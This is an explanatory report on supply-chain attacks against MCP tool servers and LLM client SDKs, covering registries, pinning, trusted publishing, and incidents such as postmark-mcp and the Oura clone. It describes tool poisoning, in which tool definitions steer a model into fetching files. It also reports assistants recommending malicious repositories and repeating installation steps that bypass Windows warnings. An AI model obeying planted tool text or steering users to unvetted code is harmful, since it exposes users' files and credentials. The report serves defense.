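# Supply-chain risks of third-party tool servers and SDKs in open-source LLM applications

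## What an LLM application depends on

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, search a database or send an email, so developers combine it with other software: a program that manages the conversation, libraries that carry messages to and from the model, and connector programs that perform these tasks. Much of this software is open source, and strangers write a good part of it. Each piece is a dependency, meaning code that the application needs in order to run and that someone outside the project can usually change.

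A supply-chain attack exploits these dependencies. CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines it as an attack in which an intruder gets into a commercial vendor's network and plants malicious code in the software before the vendor sends it to customers. This definition has to be broadened for open-source projects, which often have no vendor and no network to break into. An attacker may instead steal the account of a volunteer who maintains a popular package, or publish a new package under a familiar-looking name. In both cases, the victims install the malicious code themselves through the usual channel, believing it to be something else. Red Hat, the software company, says of LLM tools that anyone who can modify the source code of any component can compromise the people who use it. Unintentional flaws in code reach users by the same route, though they are not attacks.

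### The parts

The **host application** is the program the user opens, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the coding assistant Cursor. It keeps the conversation, decides what the model sees, and enforces the permissions the user has granted.

A **tool server** is a program that lets the model perform actions such as reading files or querying a database. Nearly all tool servers now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how a host finds and calls external tools. Each server connects to its own component within the host, called a client.

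A **client SDK** (software development kit) is a library that developers build into an application to avoid writing the messaging code themselves. Some client SDKs call models, such as litellm, which gives a program one interface to many companies' models. Others communicate over MCP. Both kinds run inside the application's own process and have all of its permissions. A model library also handles the secret key the application uses to pay for the model. Developers can use the MCP SDKs to build both servers and clients, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project noted in its July release announcement, so a flaw in one library can be present at both ends of a connection.

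Servers and SDKs mostly come from a **registry**, a public index of software. The two large package registries are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. The official MCP Registry is more of a catalogue, listing servers along with their package locations or network addresses. A **launcher**, such as npx for npm or uvx for PyPI, downloads a package and runs it in one step.

The Model Context Protocol architecture page sets out the principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the host keeps the full history. This limits what the host sends to a server, but it does not stop a server that runs as an ordinary program on the user's computer from reading the host's files off the disk.

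### Where MCP came from and how large it is

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024, along with a specification, SDKs, ready-made servers and support for local servers in Claude Desktop (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Until then, developers had been writing a separate connector for each data source. The first working version ran servers as processes on the user's own machine (Willison, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024), and much of the risk in local servers comes from that choice. A year later, ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code had adopted the protocol (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund it had founded with Block and OpenAI. The fund's board decides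 on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the current MCP governance rules, two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have final authority, and seats belong to individuals, with none reserved for companies.

Gupta (2025), in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, keeps a running count using data from the registries' interfaces. On 15 November 2026, the official MCP Registry listed 64,935 servers, and the Python and TypeScript SDKs had about 656 million downloads in the preceding thirty days, compared with about 97 million a month in December 2025. Neither figure measures the number of users, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly and a listing may be an abandoned project. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context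 Protocol Ecosystem*, crawled six unofficial marketplaces and found that fewer than half of the 17,630 raw entries remained after they removed placeholders, inactive forks and entries without working code. A registry census from August 2026 gives a later view of what the official listings contain. Anthropic's directory of servers for Claude is far smaller, with just over 950 servers according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026).

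### One tool call from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol project's tutorial for beginners connects Claude Desktop to a server that can read, create, move and search files. The user opens a configuration file and pastes in an entry, which amounts to this command:

```
npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem /Users/username/Desktop /Users/username/Downloads
```

The launcher comes first, followed by `-y`, which approves installing the package without a prompt. The package's name comes next, with no version number, and then two folders that the server may use.

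**The configuration.** No new code has run at this point, but somebody wrote that line and the user most likely copied it. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) warns that attackers can spread harmful commands through code repositories, documentation and social media. Delimarsky's proposal, which the project has adopted, requires hosts that offer one-click server installation to show the exact command in full and wait for approval. This helps when the command itself is malicious, but much less when an attacker has taken over the package, because the command above would look exactly the same.

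When the user restarts Claude Desktop, the host runs the command with the user's permissions. If the machine has no usable copy of the package, npx downloads it from npm, along with the packages it requires and the packages those require in turn. A package installed only because another package requires it is a **transitive dependency**. The user typed one name but may receive dozens of packages. Each has its own maintainers, and any of them, or anyone who has stolen their publishing credentials, can change what the user downloads.

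The host starts the server as a subprocess, a program running under its control. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the two exchange messages, one per line, through the server's standard input and output, the plain text channels that every program has. The subprocess runs the server author's code and the code of every package that the server loads. All of this code runs with the permissions of the user's account, and the tutorial warns that it can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand.

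The command names two folders, but the host only passes those names to the server and relies on the server's own code to stay within them. A malicious version could ignore this limit and read the user's passwords from a neighboring folder. The operating system would have to enforce the restriction. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends, but does not require, that hosts run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges. The SDK runs whatever command the configuration gives it, and security researchers and Anthropic have disagreed about this design.

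**The list of tools.** The host sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition for each tool: its name, a description in ordinary language, and a list of the parameters it accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, with a one-line description and one required parameter, the location. The server's code produces all of this text, so whoever controls the code controls the text. The specification also allows the list to change later, and recommends that servers that support change notices send one to hosts that have asked for them.

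When the user types a question, such as which work-related files are in the downloads folder, the host uses its client SDK to send the model the question and the tool definitions. Claude runs on machines that Anthropic controls or rents, and the model has no permissions of its own on the user's computer. It outputs text that names a tool and supplies the arguments. An outsider can influence the model's choice of tool only through what the model reads, and a host with several servers may send the model all their definitions at once. Two servers may offer tools with the same name, such as `search`, and the specification leaves it to the host to tell them apart.

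When the model chooses a tool, the host sends the server a `tools/call` request. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve the request first. The specification recommends this prompt but doesn't require it. It also recommends showing the user the inputs before sending them, in case they contain private information. The user's approval covers only that request. The server has been running since the application started, and nothing it does on its own requires approval.

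The server reads the folder and returns text, which the host adds to the conversation for the model to use in its answer. Whoever controls the server's code can shape that text, and so can whoever created the files. The specification advises hosts to validate results before passing them on. If a server has declared a format for its results, the host can check them against it, which catches malformed data but would not catch a false sentence or one written to steer the model.

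### Pinning and lock files

The command in the tutorial lets the launcher choose the version. **Version pinning** means asking for one exact release instead. In uvx, the user does this by writing the tool's name, an @ sign and the version number, according to *Using tools* by Astral, the company that develops uvx. Without a pin, uvx picks the newest release the first time. After that it reuses its stored copy until the user clears the cache, asks for another version or forces a refresh, according to the documentation of pipx, a similar launcher. An unpinned server therefore doesn't necessarily change every time it starts, but it changes when the launcher next has to build a fresh copy, and the user rarely chooses that time deliberately.

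Pinning the server fixes the version of its own package but not the versions of the packages it depends on. In *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, an employee of the AI company FutureSearch describes how this exposed the company to an attack. The company's own, mostly retired server required litellm without specifying a version. When Cursor started the server automatically, uvx fetched the latest litellm, which was malware that attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. This happened without anyone calling a tool or tricking a model. Pinning only the server would not have prevented it, because the attackers had changed litellm rather than the server's package.

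A **lock file** records the exact version of every package in the installation, including transitive dependencies, along with a cryptographic hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the package does. The installer rejects any package that doesn't match. This keeps out new malicious releases and tampered copies of old ones. It does not check whether the recorded versions were safe to begin with, so a developer who creates the lock file during an attack will lock in the malware.

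### Local and remote servers

The file server above is a **local server**, which runs on the user's machine and usually communicates with the host over the stdio transport just described. A **remote server** runs on its operator's machine, and the host reaches it over the network. In the current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the host sends each message to a remote server as an ordinary web request to a single address. The steps from `tools/list` onward are the same for both, but the operator of a remote server handles the download and startup, so the user doesn't see them.

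After the litellm incident, FutureSearch moved to a remote server, reasoning that a compromised package could then no longer reach users' files. This does protect the user's own disk, which is a large gain. But the operator still installs packages from the same registries, and a malicious one would run on a machine that may hold the data and credentials of many customers. The user also gives up some control. With a local server, a careful user can inspect the package, pin it and decline the next update. The operator of a remote server can replace the code between calls without changing the address in the user's configuration, and a lock file on the user's machine doesn't control what the operator runs.

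## How tool servers compare with npm and PyPI packages

Many tool servers are distributed as ordinary packages, so they can have the same problems that npm and PyPI packages have had over the past decade. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the official MCP Registry in August 2026. Of these, 73.1% pointed to a package and 35.9% gave the address of a remote server (some did both), which means more than a quarter had no package. The package share includes container images and other formats besides npm and PyPI, and a server with ten published versions counts ten times, so the figures describe listings rather than what people run.

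### How attackers get into package registries

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) describes 174 malicious packages, collected by hand, that attackers had used on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. The packages date from November 2015 to November 2019. The paper organizes the attackers' methods into two attack trees, diagrams with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. One tree covers getting malicious code into the packages a victim installs. The other covers getting that code to run, which may happen during installation, when a program loads the package, or only under conditions the attacker has chosen.

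The easiest attack is to register a package whose name differs from a popular one by a letter or a hyphen, then wait for somebody to mistype it. This requires no access to anyone's account, but the attacker starts with no users. Taking over a maintainer's account is harder, but it gives the attacker access to all of the package's existing users. The attacker needs a password or a publishing token, which lets a program publish without logging in. They can then publish a malicious update under the package's real name, and every installation that accepts the newest version fetches it. Someone with legitimate access can publish the same update without stealing credentials.

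Instead of taking over an account, an attacker can break into the build pipeline, the automated service that turns source code into a package and publishes it. The malicious code may then appear only in the published package, where reading the source would not reveal it. Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision, was attacked this way in December 2024, and four of its releases were malicious. Larson, writing on PyPI's blog, traced the attack to the project's workflows on GitHub Actions, a service many projects use to test and publish code, and then to the project's PyPI token. The attackers did not exploit a flaw in PyPI, which accepted the uploads because they came with valid credentials.

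*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) classifies attacks at every stage from a contributor's code change to the package's distribution, regardless of language or registry. The 17 experts and 134 developers surveyed judged the taxonomy correct and comprehensive, and rated the usefulness and cost of safeguards. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023) presents the taxonomy and Risk Explorer, an open-source online tool for browsing it. Nearly everything in such a taxonomy applies to a tool server on npm, because it concerns how code reaches the user, not what the code does afterwards.

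A compromise spreads further when more packages depend on the compromised one. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann et al., 2019) found npm's packages so densely connected that malicious code in a single one may affect thousands of others. One compromised maintainer account could also do great damage. The paper concluded that vetting the code of selected packages and relying on trusted maintainers could significantly reduce the risk. Few other packages depend on a typical tool server, so hijacking it mostly harms its own users. Many more depend on a client SDK such as litellm, which is how malware reached FutureSearch's half-forgotten server even though nobody had targeted it.

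### What the registries built in response

**Fixed releases.** The contents of an npm version never change, so an attacker has to publish a new version. A PyPI release can hold several files, such as one per operating system, and maintainers used to be able to add files to a release of any age. An attacker with a stolen token could have poisoned a version that people had trusted for years, though Larson knew of no case in which anyone had abused this gap. PyPI now rejects new files on releases older than 14 days, and a lock file with hashes protects users even within those 14 days.

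**Two-factor login.** A password alone is no longer enough to publish by hand. GitHub, which owns npm, has been steering maintainers from six-digit codes to passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that work only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect them as it can a code. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) also announced shorter lifetimes for publishing tokens and set mid-November 2025 as the date for revoking the older "classic" tokens. PyPI has required two-factor login since January 2024, according to Robert's comparison of the two registries on a personal blog.

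A build pipeline cannot tap a security key, so it publishes with a stored token, and some tokens are designed to bypass two-factor authentication. GitHub began retiring the most sensitive uses of these bypass tokens in July 2026 (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*).

**Trusted publishing** eliminates the stored token. npm made it generally available in July 2025, about two years after PyPI. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes the steps. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token. npm checks the token against the maintainer's settings and, if they match, issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so an attacker who copies the pipeline's settings a week later gets no usable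 credential.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, rates publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor login, rather than from a pipeline, as the most secure option today, because a pipeline has more opaque parts and a break-in there can do more harm. It concedes that publishing by hand slows larger teams down. The Ultralytics attack, which began in the pipeline, gives the foundation's view some support. Trusted publishing also hasn't always replaced long-lived tokens. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted-publishing configuration per package, and some maintainers kept a long-lived token for whatever the configuration didn't cover, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges.

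**Provenance attestations.** A package released through trusted publishing automatically gets a signed statement of its source and build environment, unless the maintainer opts out (GitHub, 2025). Anyone can use the statement to check that the package came from its claimed source repository. The statement does not show that the code is safe, and attackers have published malicious packages with valid provenance (SLSA, 2026).

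**Scanning, reports and quarantine.** npm lets maintainers stage a release so that it goes live only after they approve it, and since September 2026 they can approve it only after a malware scan has finished. Registries rely heavily on reports from users and security companies to catch malware that gets through. PyPI's administrators can quarantine a reported project, which stops installers from fetching it while they investigate. Because somebody has to look at a release before they can report it, users may also set a cooldown, which makes them wait before installing a new release while others try it.

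**Install scripts.** For most of npm's history, installing a package also ran any install scripts included in it or its transitive dependencies. npm v12, released on 8 July 2026, blocks these scripts by default. According to GitHub's advance announcement (2026), a project must now list the packages whose scripts it allows. The new version also refuses dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user permits them.

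### The npm trusted-publishing flaw of October 2026

Trusted publishing works only if npm identifies the right repository. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed that npm had been identifying repositories by name. GitHub's identity tokens also include ID numbers for the repository and its owner that stay the same after renaming, but npm did not check them until the repository's first successful release. Golan Myers of Bloom compared the result to "a lock that checks the address on the door" (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026).

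If a maintainer sets up trusted publishing and then renames, moves or deletes the repository before publishing anything from it, an attacker can create a new repository under the old name. The attacker then adds a workflow file with the filename configured in npm and runs it. GitHub signs a token containing the expected repository name, npm matches it to the maintainer's configuration, and npm issues the attacker a credential for the maintainer's package. Bloom carried out the full attack on a package of its own. The resulting release had a valid provenance attestation that named the attacker's repository. Because that repository has the same name the maintainer registered, a user who compared the two might notice nothing.

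Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, according to Zorz. That averages several hundred downloads per package, so most were probably small, though large packages can depend on small ones. When an owner renames or deletes an account, GitHub already blocks reuse of the name of any repository that people had cloned more than 100 times in the preceding week. Myers said that Bloom counted only names that an attacker could claim despite this rule. It is not known whether anyone exploited the flaw.

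GitHub received the report on 6 June and confirmed it three days later. Under the fix it announced on 2 October, a new configuration expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes successfully, and that first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. This limits a previously open-ended exposure to two days. Zorz points out that GitHub did not say in its statement whether it had also secured configurations that had published before the change. A tool server on npm would have been open to the same takeover if its author had set up trusted publishing and then given up the repository's name before releasing anything from it, since someone else could then have claimed the name. The MCP Registry's rules would not have prevented this.

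### What the official MCP Registry checks

The MCP Registry stores records that describe servers and point to them, but no code. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* still labels the service a preview. The project expects marketplaces to copy the data, perhaps once an hour, and to add their own checks before host applications use it.

The MCP Registry is stricter about names than npm and PyPI, where a plain name goes to whoever registers it first. Its publishers log in through GitHub or prove control of a web domain, and the method determines which names they may use. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a GitHub user called alice, who may publish only under names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. The owner of example.com may use names that begin with `com.example`. The registry cannot prevent somebody from opening a GitHub account called a1ice and publishing under that lookalike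 name.

The MCP Registry also checks that the package contains the server's name. An npm package must have the name in a field called `mcpName`, and a PyPI package must have it in its README, where it may be hidden in a comment (Model Context Protocol, *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*). Only someone who can publish the package can add the name, so a stranger cannot list that package as their own server. The stranger can still copy the code into a new package and list that.

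The MCP Registry looks for the name in a label on container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* lists a 2026 bug in this check. When the site hosting the image refused the lookup because of too many requests, the registry accepted the listing without checking the label. It treated a failed lookup as an error for every other package type.

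For remote servers, the registry verifies the name but not the address. Someone who controls example.com can publish `com.example/weather` and point it to a server on a different domain, and several publishers can list the same address. The project's guide to remote servers tells marketplaces not to treat a shared address as evidence that the publisher owns the server or that the server's owner has endorsed the listing.

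Model Context Protocol states that a version's registry record cannot change once published and, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that authors cannot delete their servers. However, Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 records, because the registry's format has no place for them. A server can therefore give the model completely different instructions while its registry entry stays the same.

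**Moderation.** Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The project's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities. They have asked users to flag bad entries since the launch in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol (2025)). A user who finds a malicious server should report it both to the MCP Registry and to the registry that hosts the package, such as npm or PyPI.

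The project leaves code scanning to the package registries and the marketplaces. This is reasonable for a server on npm, since scanning the same files again would add little. But a server that exists only at a web address has no package registry to scan it, and its code may be secret, so the only outside checks are those a marketplace chooses to run.

### Property by property

| | npm or PyPI package | Tool server listed as a package | Remote tool server |
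|---|---|---|---|
| **Name and ownership** | A plain name goes to the first account that registers it | The MCP Registry checks the publisher's GitHub account or domain and looks for the server's name in the package | Same check of account or domain; no check of who controls the address |
| **Immutability** | Published files cannot change; PyPI accepts additional files for 14 days | Same for the package; the registry record cannot change either | The record cannot change, but the code behind the address can |
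| **Review** | Malware scans and user reports | Mostly the package registry's scans and reports | Whatever a marketplace chooses to do |
| **What is signed** | Source and build process, if the package has a provenance attestation | Same for the package, but no signature on the tool definitions sent to the host | The encrypted connection identifies the domain, not the code |
| **When code runs** | When a program loads it; npm's install scripts now need permission | As soon as the host starts the server | On the operator's machine, at any time |
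| **Permissions** | Those of the program that loads it | Usually those of the user's account | None on the user's disk; it receives what the host sends |
| **Updates** | A lock file holds the version | The launcher may fetch a newer version unless the user has pinned one | The operator can replace the code between calls |
| **Removal** | Registry staff withdraw the release | Registry staff withdraw the package; the MCP Registry marks its record "deleted" | The MCP Registry can mark the record, but only the operator or its hosting company can switch the server off |

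npm's change to install scripts protects a library better than it protects a tool server. A library whose script npm has blocked does nothing until some program loads it, which gives a developer or a scanner a chance to notice the problem. A launcher gives them no such chance, since it starts the server straight away. The attacker has no need of an install script and can put the malicious code in the server's main program, or in any dependency that the program loads.

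The permissions in the two package columns are much the same, because a malicious library that a developer runs at a terminal also has the developer's full permissions, but the settings differ. A build often lasts a few minutes on a rented machine that holds little worth stealing except publishing credentials, while a local tool server can run all day on the computer where its user reads email and keeps passwords.

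Removal is less effective than it appears in the table. When npm or PyPI withdraws a release, new installations stop, but a launcher with a stored copy can keep running it. Marking a server "deleted" in the MCP Registry is even less effective. The record stays readable, marketplaces may drop the server from their lists at the next update, and the configuration files of users who have already installed it don't change.

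### How much of this is new

The risks in the middle column may look familiar to anyone who has defended npm. Lookalike names, stolen accounts, malicious updates and compromised builds work against a local server as they do against any other package, and the usual defenses work too. The malware that reached FutureSearch didn't need a model. Remote servers have a precedent in web services, which have always been able to change their code without telling anyone. Socket, a supply-chain security company, compared the official registry to npm and pip, PyPI's installer, and said that it was "doing for AI agents" what they had done for developers.

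Tool servers differ from npm packages in how their descriptions are used. An npm package's description helps a person decide whether to install it, but the installer takes no instructions from it. A model chooses which tools to use and what data to send them partly based on the tool definitions. Whoever writes a definition can therefore try to steer those choices, which is the basis of tool poisoning. The definition may be the only malicious part of the server, so a malware scanner that looks for code that steals files can miss a plain-English instruction for the model to fetch one.

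How much a server gains by misleading the model depends on what it could do without the model's help. An ordinary local server can already read the user's files directly, so it gains comparatively little, mainly access to accounts that only other servers can reach. The skeptic is therefore largely right about local servers as most people run them today. But a remote server, or a local one in a well-configured sandbox, cannot open the user's files, and misleading the model may be its only way to get at them. Moving servers off the user's machine, as FutureSearch did, reduces the familiar risk of direct access, so misleading the model makes up a larger share of the remaining risk.

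Ordinary packages are moving toward the same problem, because when an agent picks an npm package, a model may be the only reader of its description. Bloom, a security company, estimates from data on dozens of organizations it monitors that AI coding agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. The numbers at other workplaces may be quite different.

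## Fake and lookalike tool servers

An attacker can get a hostile tool server onto someone's computer by publishing one that looks useful and waiting for people to install it, without stealing an account or breaking into a registry. A user looking for a server that connects an assistant to an email service, for example, sees a name, a publisher, a README, and a few popularity figures, all of which an attacker can copy or fake. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes several attacks on MCP that need no elaborate malware because they exploit people's default trust in names and descriptions.

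### Copied names

npm lets an organization reserve a scope, a prefix that only its own members can publish under. The Model Context Protocol project did this for its GitHub server, `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. The name `mcp-server-github` has no scope, so anyone could register it, and by June 2026 somebody had. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes the result. When a user installed the package, a script sent the computer's name, the current folder, the operating system and some software versions to a web address that the package's author controlled.

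A package called `mcp-server-postgres` did the same to people looking for the project's database server. The package's author described it as a "canary" for research into npx confusion, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026). When npx doesn't recognize a command, it looks for a package of that name, so a user who types a tool's command name instead of its package name may run a stranger's code. Neither package collected passwords or keys. Both reported to the same address, which suggests a single author.

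Amazon Inspector, the scanner that reported the two packages, still classified them as supply-chain attacks because nobody who installed them had agreed to send anything. GitHub goes further in its notice, telling users to treat the computer as fully compromised. That seems excessive for the recorded behavior, but a password stealer under the same name would have reached the same people. Both packages relied on install scripts, which npm v12 has blocked by default since July.

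A similar name does not prove bad intent. UpGuard, a security company, counted between 3 and 15 lookalikes per brand on MCP.so, a directory it describes as unmoderated. Some of these may be honest connectors written by volunteers, and if a service has never released its own server, a volunteer's may be the only one available. The user then has to judge the publisher and the code, but the postmark-mcp case shows that these checks can be of little help.

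### postmark-mcp

Postmark sends email, such as password resets and invoices, for other companies' software. In 2025, its owner ActiveCampaign was developing an MCP server on GitHub. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), the server had four tools: two for sending email, with and without a template, one for listing templates and one for delivery statistics. Postmark had not published the server on npm, so the name `postmark-mcp` was still available there.

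On 15 September 2025, another developer uploaded a copy of the code to npm under that name. The Hacker News reported that the developer's account maintained 31 other packages. Koi, the security company that later discovered the attack, found a GitHub profile with a real name and a history of legitimate projects, so the publisher would have seemed like an ordinary software engineer to anyone who checked. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as they were supposed to, and a user who compared their code with Postmark's would have found no important difference.

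Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that put an address at giftshop.club in the BCC (blind carbon copy) field of every email, so that address received a copy without the other recipients knowing. If a user asked an assistant to email a customer, the model would call the sending tool with the customer's address, a subject and the text. The server would add the hidden recipient and pass the message to Postmark, which would deliver both copies. The server would then accurately report that the email had been sent.

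The stolen copy traveled through Postmark, the one service that the server was supposed to contact, so a firewall that looked for connections to unfamiliar addresses would not have flagged it. The evidence was in the email logs, which Koi and Postmark both told users to check.

Koi says its scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behavior had changed. It published its findings on 25 September, eight days after the malicious release, and called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. When Koi asked the developer for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) publicly recorded the case the next day. Copies already on users' machines kept sending mail to the hidden address after the deletion. Nobody has established the developer's motive.

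Postmark said that it "had absolutely nothing to do with this package" and that its own API and services were unaffected. It told users to remove the package and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email while it was installed.

The number of stolen emails is unknown. The Hacker News reported 1,643 total downloads of the server, but these include the clean versions, and some probably came from automated systems that copy or scan new npm releases. Koi offered what it called a "guestimate" of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. It started from a count of 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as a separate organization, which gave 300 organizations. It then assumed that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. This method would count one company that installed the server on twenty laptops as several organizations, and it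 might also count a developer who tried the server once and never sent an email as an organization.

The malicious version appeared about two days after the first upload. This also doesn't fit Koi's account, which presents the case as an example of a tool that works properly for months and becomes part of a team's routine before turning malicious. The developer's account had a history, but the package had almost none, and a run of clean version numbers made it look more mature than it was. Anyone who checked the upload dates could have noticed how new it was.

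Koi and Semgrep, which both sell security products, draw different lessons from the case. Koi concludes that MCP's whole model is broken, because users give strangers' tools broad permissions and an assistant then runs those tools hundreds of times unattended. Semgrep calls MCP simple rather than insecure by design, and points out that the attacker used methods familiar from npm. Semgrep better explains how the code got in, since the same line would have worked in any email library. Koi's point about repeated, unattended use matters more for how long such a theft can go unnoticed.

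Semgrep also notes that users would have been safe if they had downloaded the genuine server from GitHub. That was true in this case, but GitHub also hosts many fakes.

### The cloned Oura server

Developers routinely make copies of other people's GitHub projects, called forks, to fix or extend the code. A second version of a tool server under an unfamiliar account therefore doesn't look suspicious.

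*SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack*, published by the AI security company Straiker in February 2026, describes an attack that used a copy of a real tool server. The original server, by Tomek Korbak, lets an assistant read sleep and readiness data from the Oura Ring, a health tracker. The attackers put the copy on GitHub under a new account. The copy's source code matched Korbak's, and its page listed several contributors but not Korbak.

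The malware was in the release archive, the ZIP file offered for download. The archive contained an extra file, `resource.txt`, which was a heavily disguised program. A careful user could have read all the source code on the page, found nothing wrong, and still been infected by the archive. The program installed SmartLoader, which set up scheduled tasks named after an audio driver to keep itself running. SmartLoader then fetched StealC, which steals browser passwords, login sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and developers' access keys.

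SmartLoader's operators had previously hidden it in game cheats and cracked software, according to The Hacker News (2026). Developers are more valuable victims because their computers often hold keys to company systems. The cloned server was still listed on MCP Market, a directory of tool servers, when The Hacker News published its report.

Straiker concluded that the attackers had spent months building a network of at least five fake GitHub accounts to make the clone look established. At least one of these accounts, `punkpeye`, probably belongs to a real person. *Backing up the MCP ecosystem* (2025), a blog post from the MCP server directory Glama, predates the campaign and has an author with the same name. GitHub compiles its contributor lists from the author details recorded with each code change, and whoever makes the change can fill these in freely, so a real developer can appear on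 a malicious project without having touched it. This weakens the claim that the attackers patiently built a network of invented people and makes the five names unreliable as a list of culprits, but it does not cast doubt on the malware in the archive.

### How fakes reach directories and AI assistants

By July 2026, the Oura clone appeared to be a small part of a much larger operation. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in this operation, known as FakeGit, which also spreads SmartLoader. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as Skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an AI assistant a task. Island, which sells a browser for businesses, measured over 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. This figure covers the whole operation, and the three most downloaded examples Island gives are an HTML parser, a résumé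 parser and an image generator, so it doesn't show how many people installed a fake tool server.

FakeGit impersonated developers as well as copying projects. One account, `Naveenkm007`, added one character to the username of an established developer, `Naveenkm07`, and imitated the developer's profile. Another repository claimed to connect assistants to Databricks, a data analysis service, and advertised 263 tools. Its download button led to a ZIP file that contained no tool server, only a launcher, a renamed copy of a legitimate program for running scripts, and a malicious script.

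Island found the operation's repositories listed more than 600 times in public directories, including Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. It could not tell whether the attackers had submitted them or the directories had collected them automatically. Some directories reproduced the attackers' README, including the malicious download link. A user who found the same project on GitHub and in two directories might see three separate signs that it was genuine, even though all three had the same origin.

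AI assistants can also recommend malicious projects. When Island asked Gemini for a free Walmart MCP server, its first recommendation was a malicious repository. ChatGPT suggested the same one as the best place to start. Asked to find a Skill for writing video prompts, Claude Code recommended a legitimate project but offered a malicious one as an alternative. It also repeated the malicious project's installation instructions, which included clicking "Run anyway" if Windows showed a warning. In other runs, Claude Code noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the project. Island doesn't give the number of runs, so the tests don't show how often assistants make this mistake.

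An assistant may also suggest a server from memory rather than from a search. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents have been installing abandoned MCP servers they learned about from their training data. These servers are outdated rather than fake, but in both cases the user may wrongly assume that the assistant has checked the server.

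### The MIOU campaign

The Oura and Databricks fakes required the user to run a program from a ZIP file, an odd way to install a tool server that might have made some people hesitate. A later campaign removed that warning sign. The security company Apiiro described the campaign on 26 November 2026 in *MIOU: Malicious GitHub MCP Servers Install the Beretta Stealer*. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), Apiiro found 36 live repositories, mostly trading bots, wallet tools and similar programs. Two were MCP servers whose own code started the attack.

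The two servers targeted customers of Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points toward token giveaways. They offered to check a wallet's trading volume, points and eligibility for the giveaways. People who wanted this information were likely to have cryptocurrency worth stealing.

Apiiro tried 54 GitHub searches that a developer might make, and in 18 of them the first result was one of the campaign's repositories. Apiiro chose the searches itself, so that rate may not apply to GitHub searches in general. The attackers had faked the appearance of a busy project. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, forked or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked as if somebody had created them in batches. A bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, as The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) also reports.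 Apiiro judged the accounts by how they looked, which can lead to mistakes about individuals, as in the Oura case, but a few errors among 1,222 would make little difference.

The user downloaded the repository's code and added the server to the configuration of their AI assistant (Claude, Cursor or Cline). The user did not have to do anything else for the attack to work. The server was written in Python, and its main function had a decorator, which is a line above a function that wraps it in additional code. This decorator started a hidden task as soon as the assistant launched the server.

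In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server first installed its dependencies. After about 18 seconds, it downloaded an encrypted file of around 10 MB, and a hidden second process loaded the contents directly into memory. The next time the server started, it reached this point in about 7 seconds. This all happened before the assistant made its first tool call. The attack did not exploit a flaw in the assistant or try to mislead the model.

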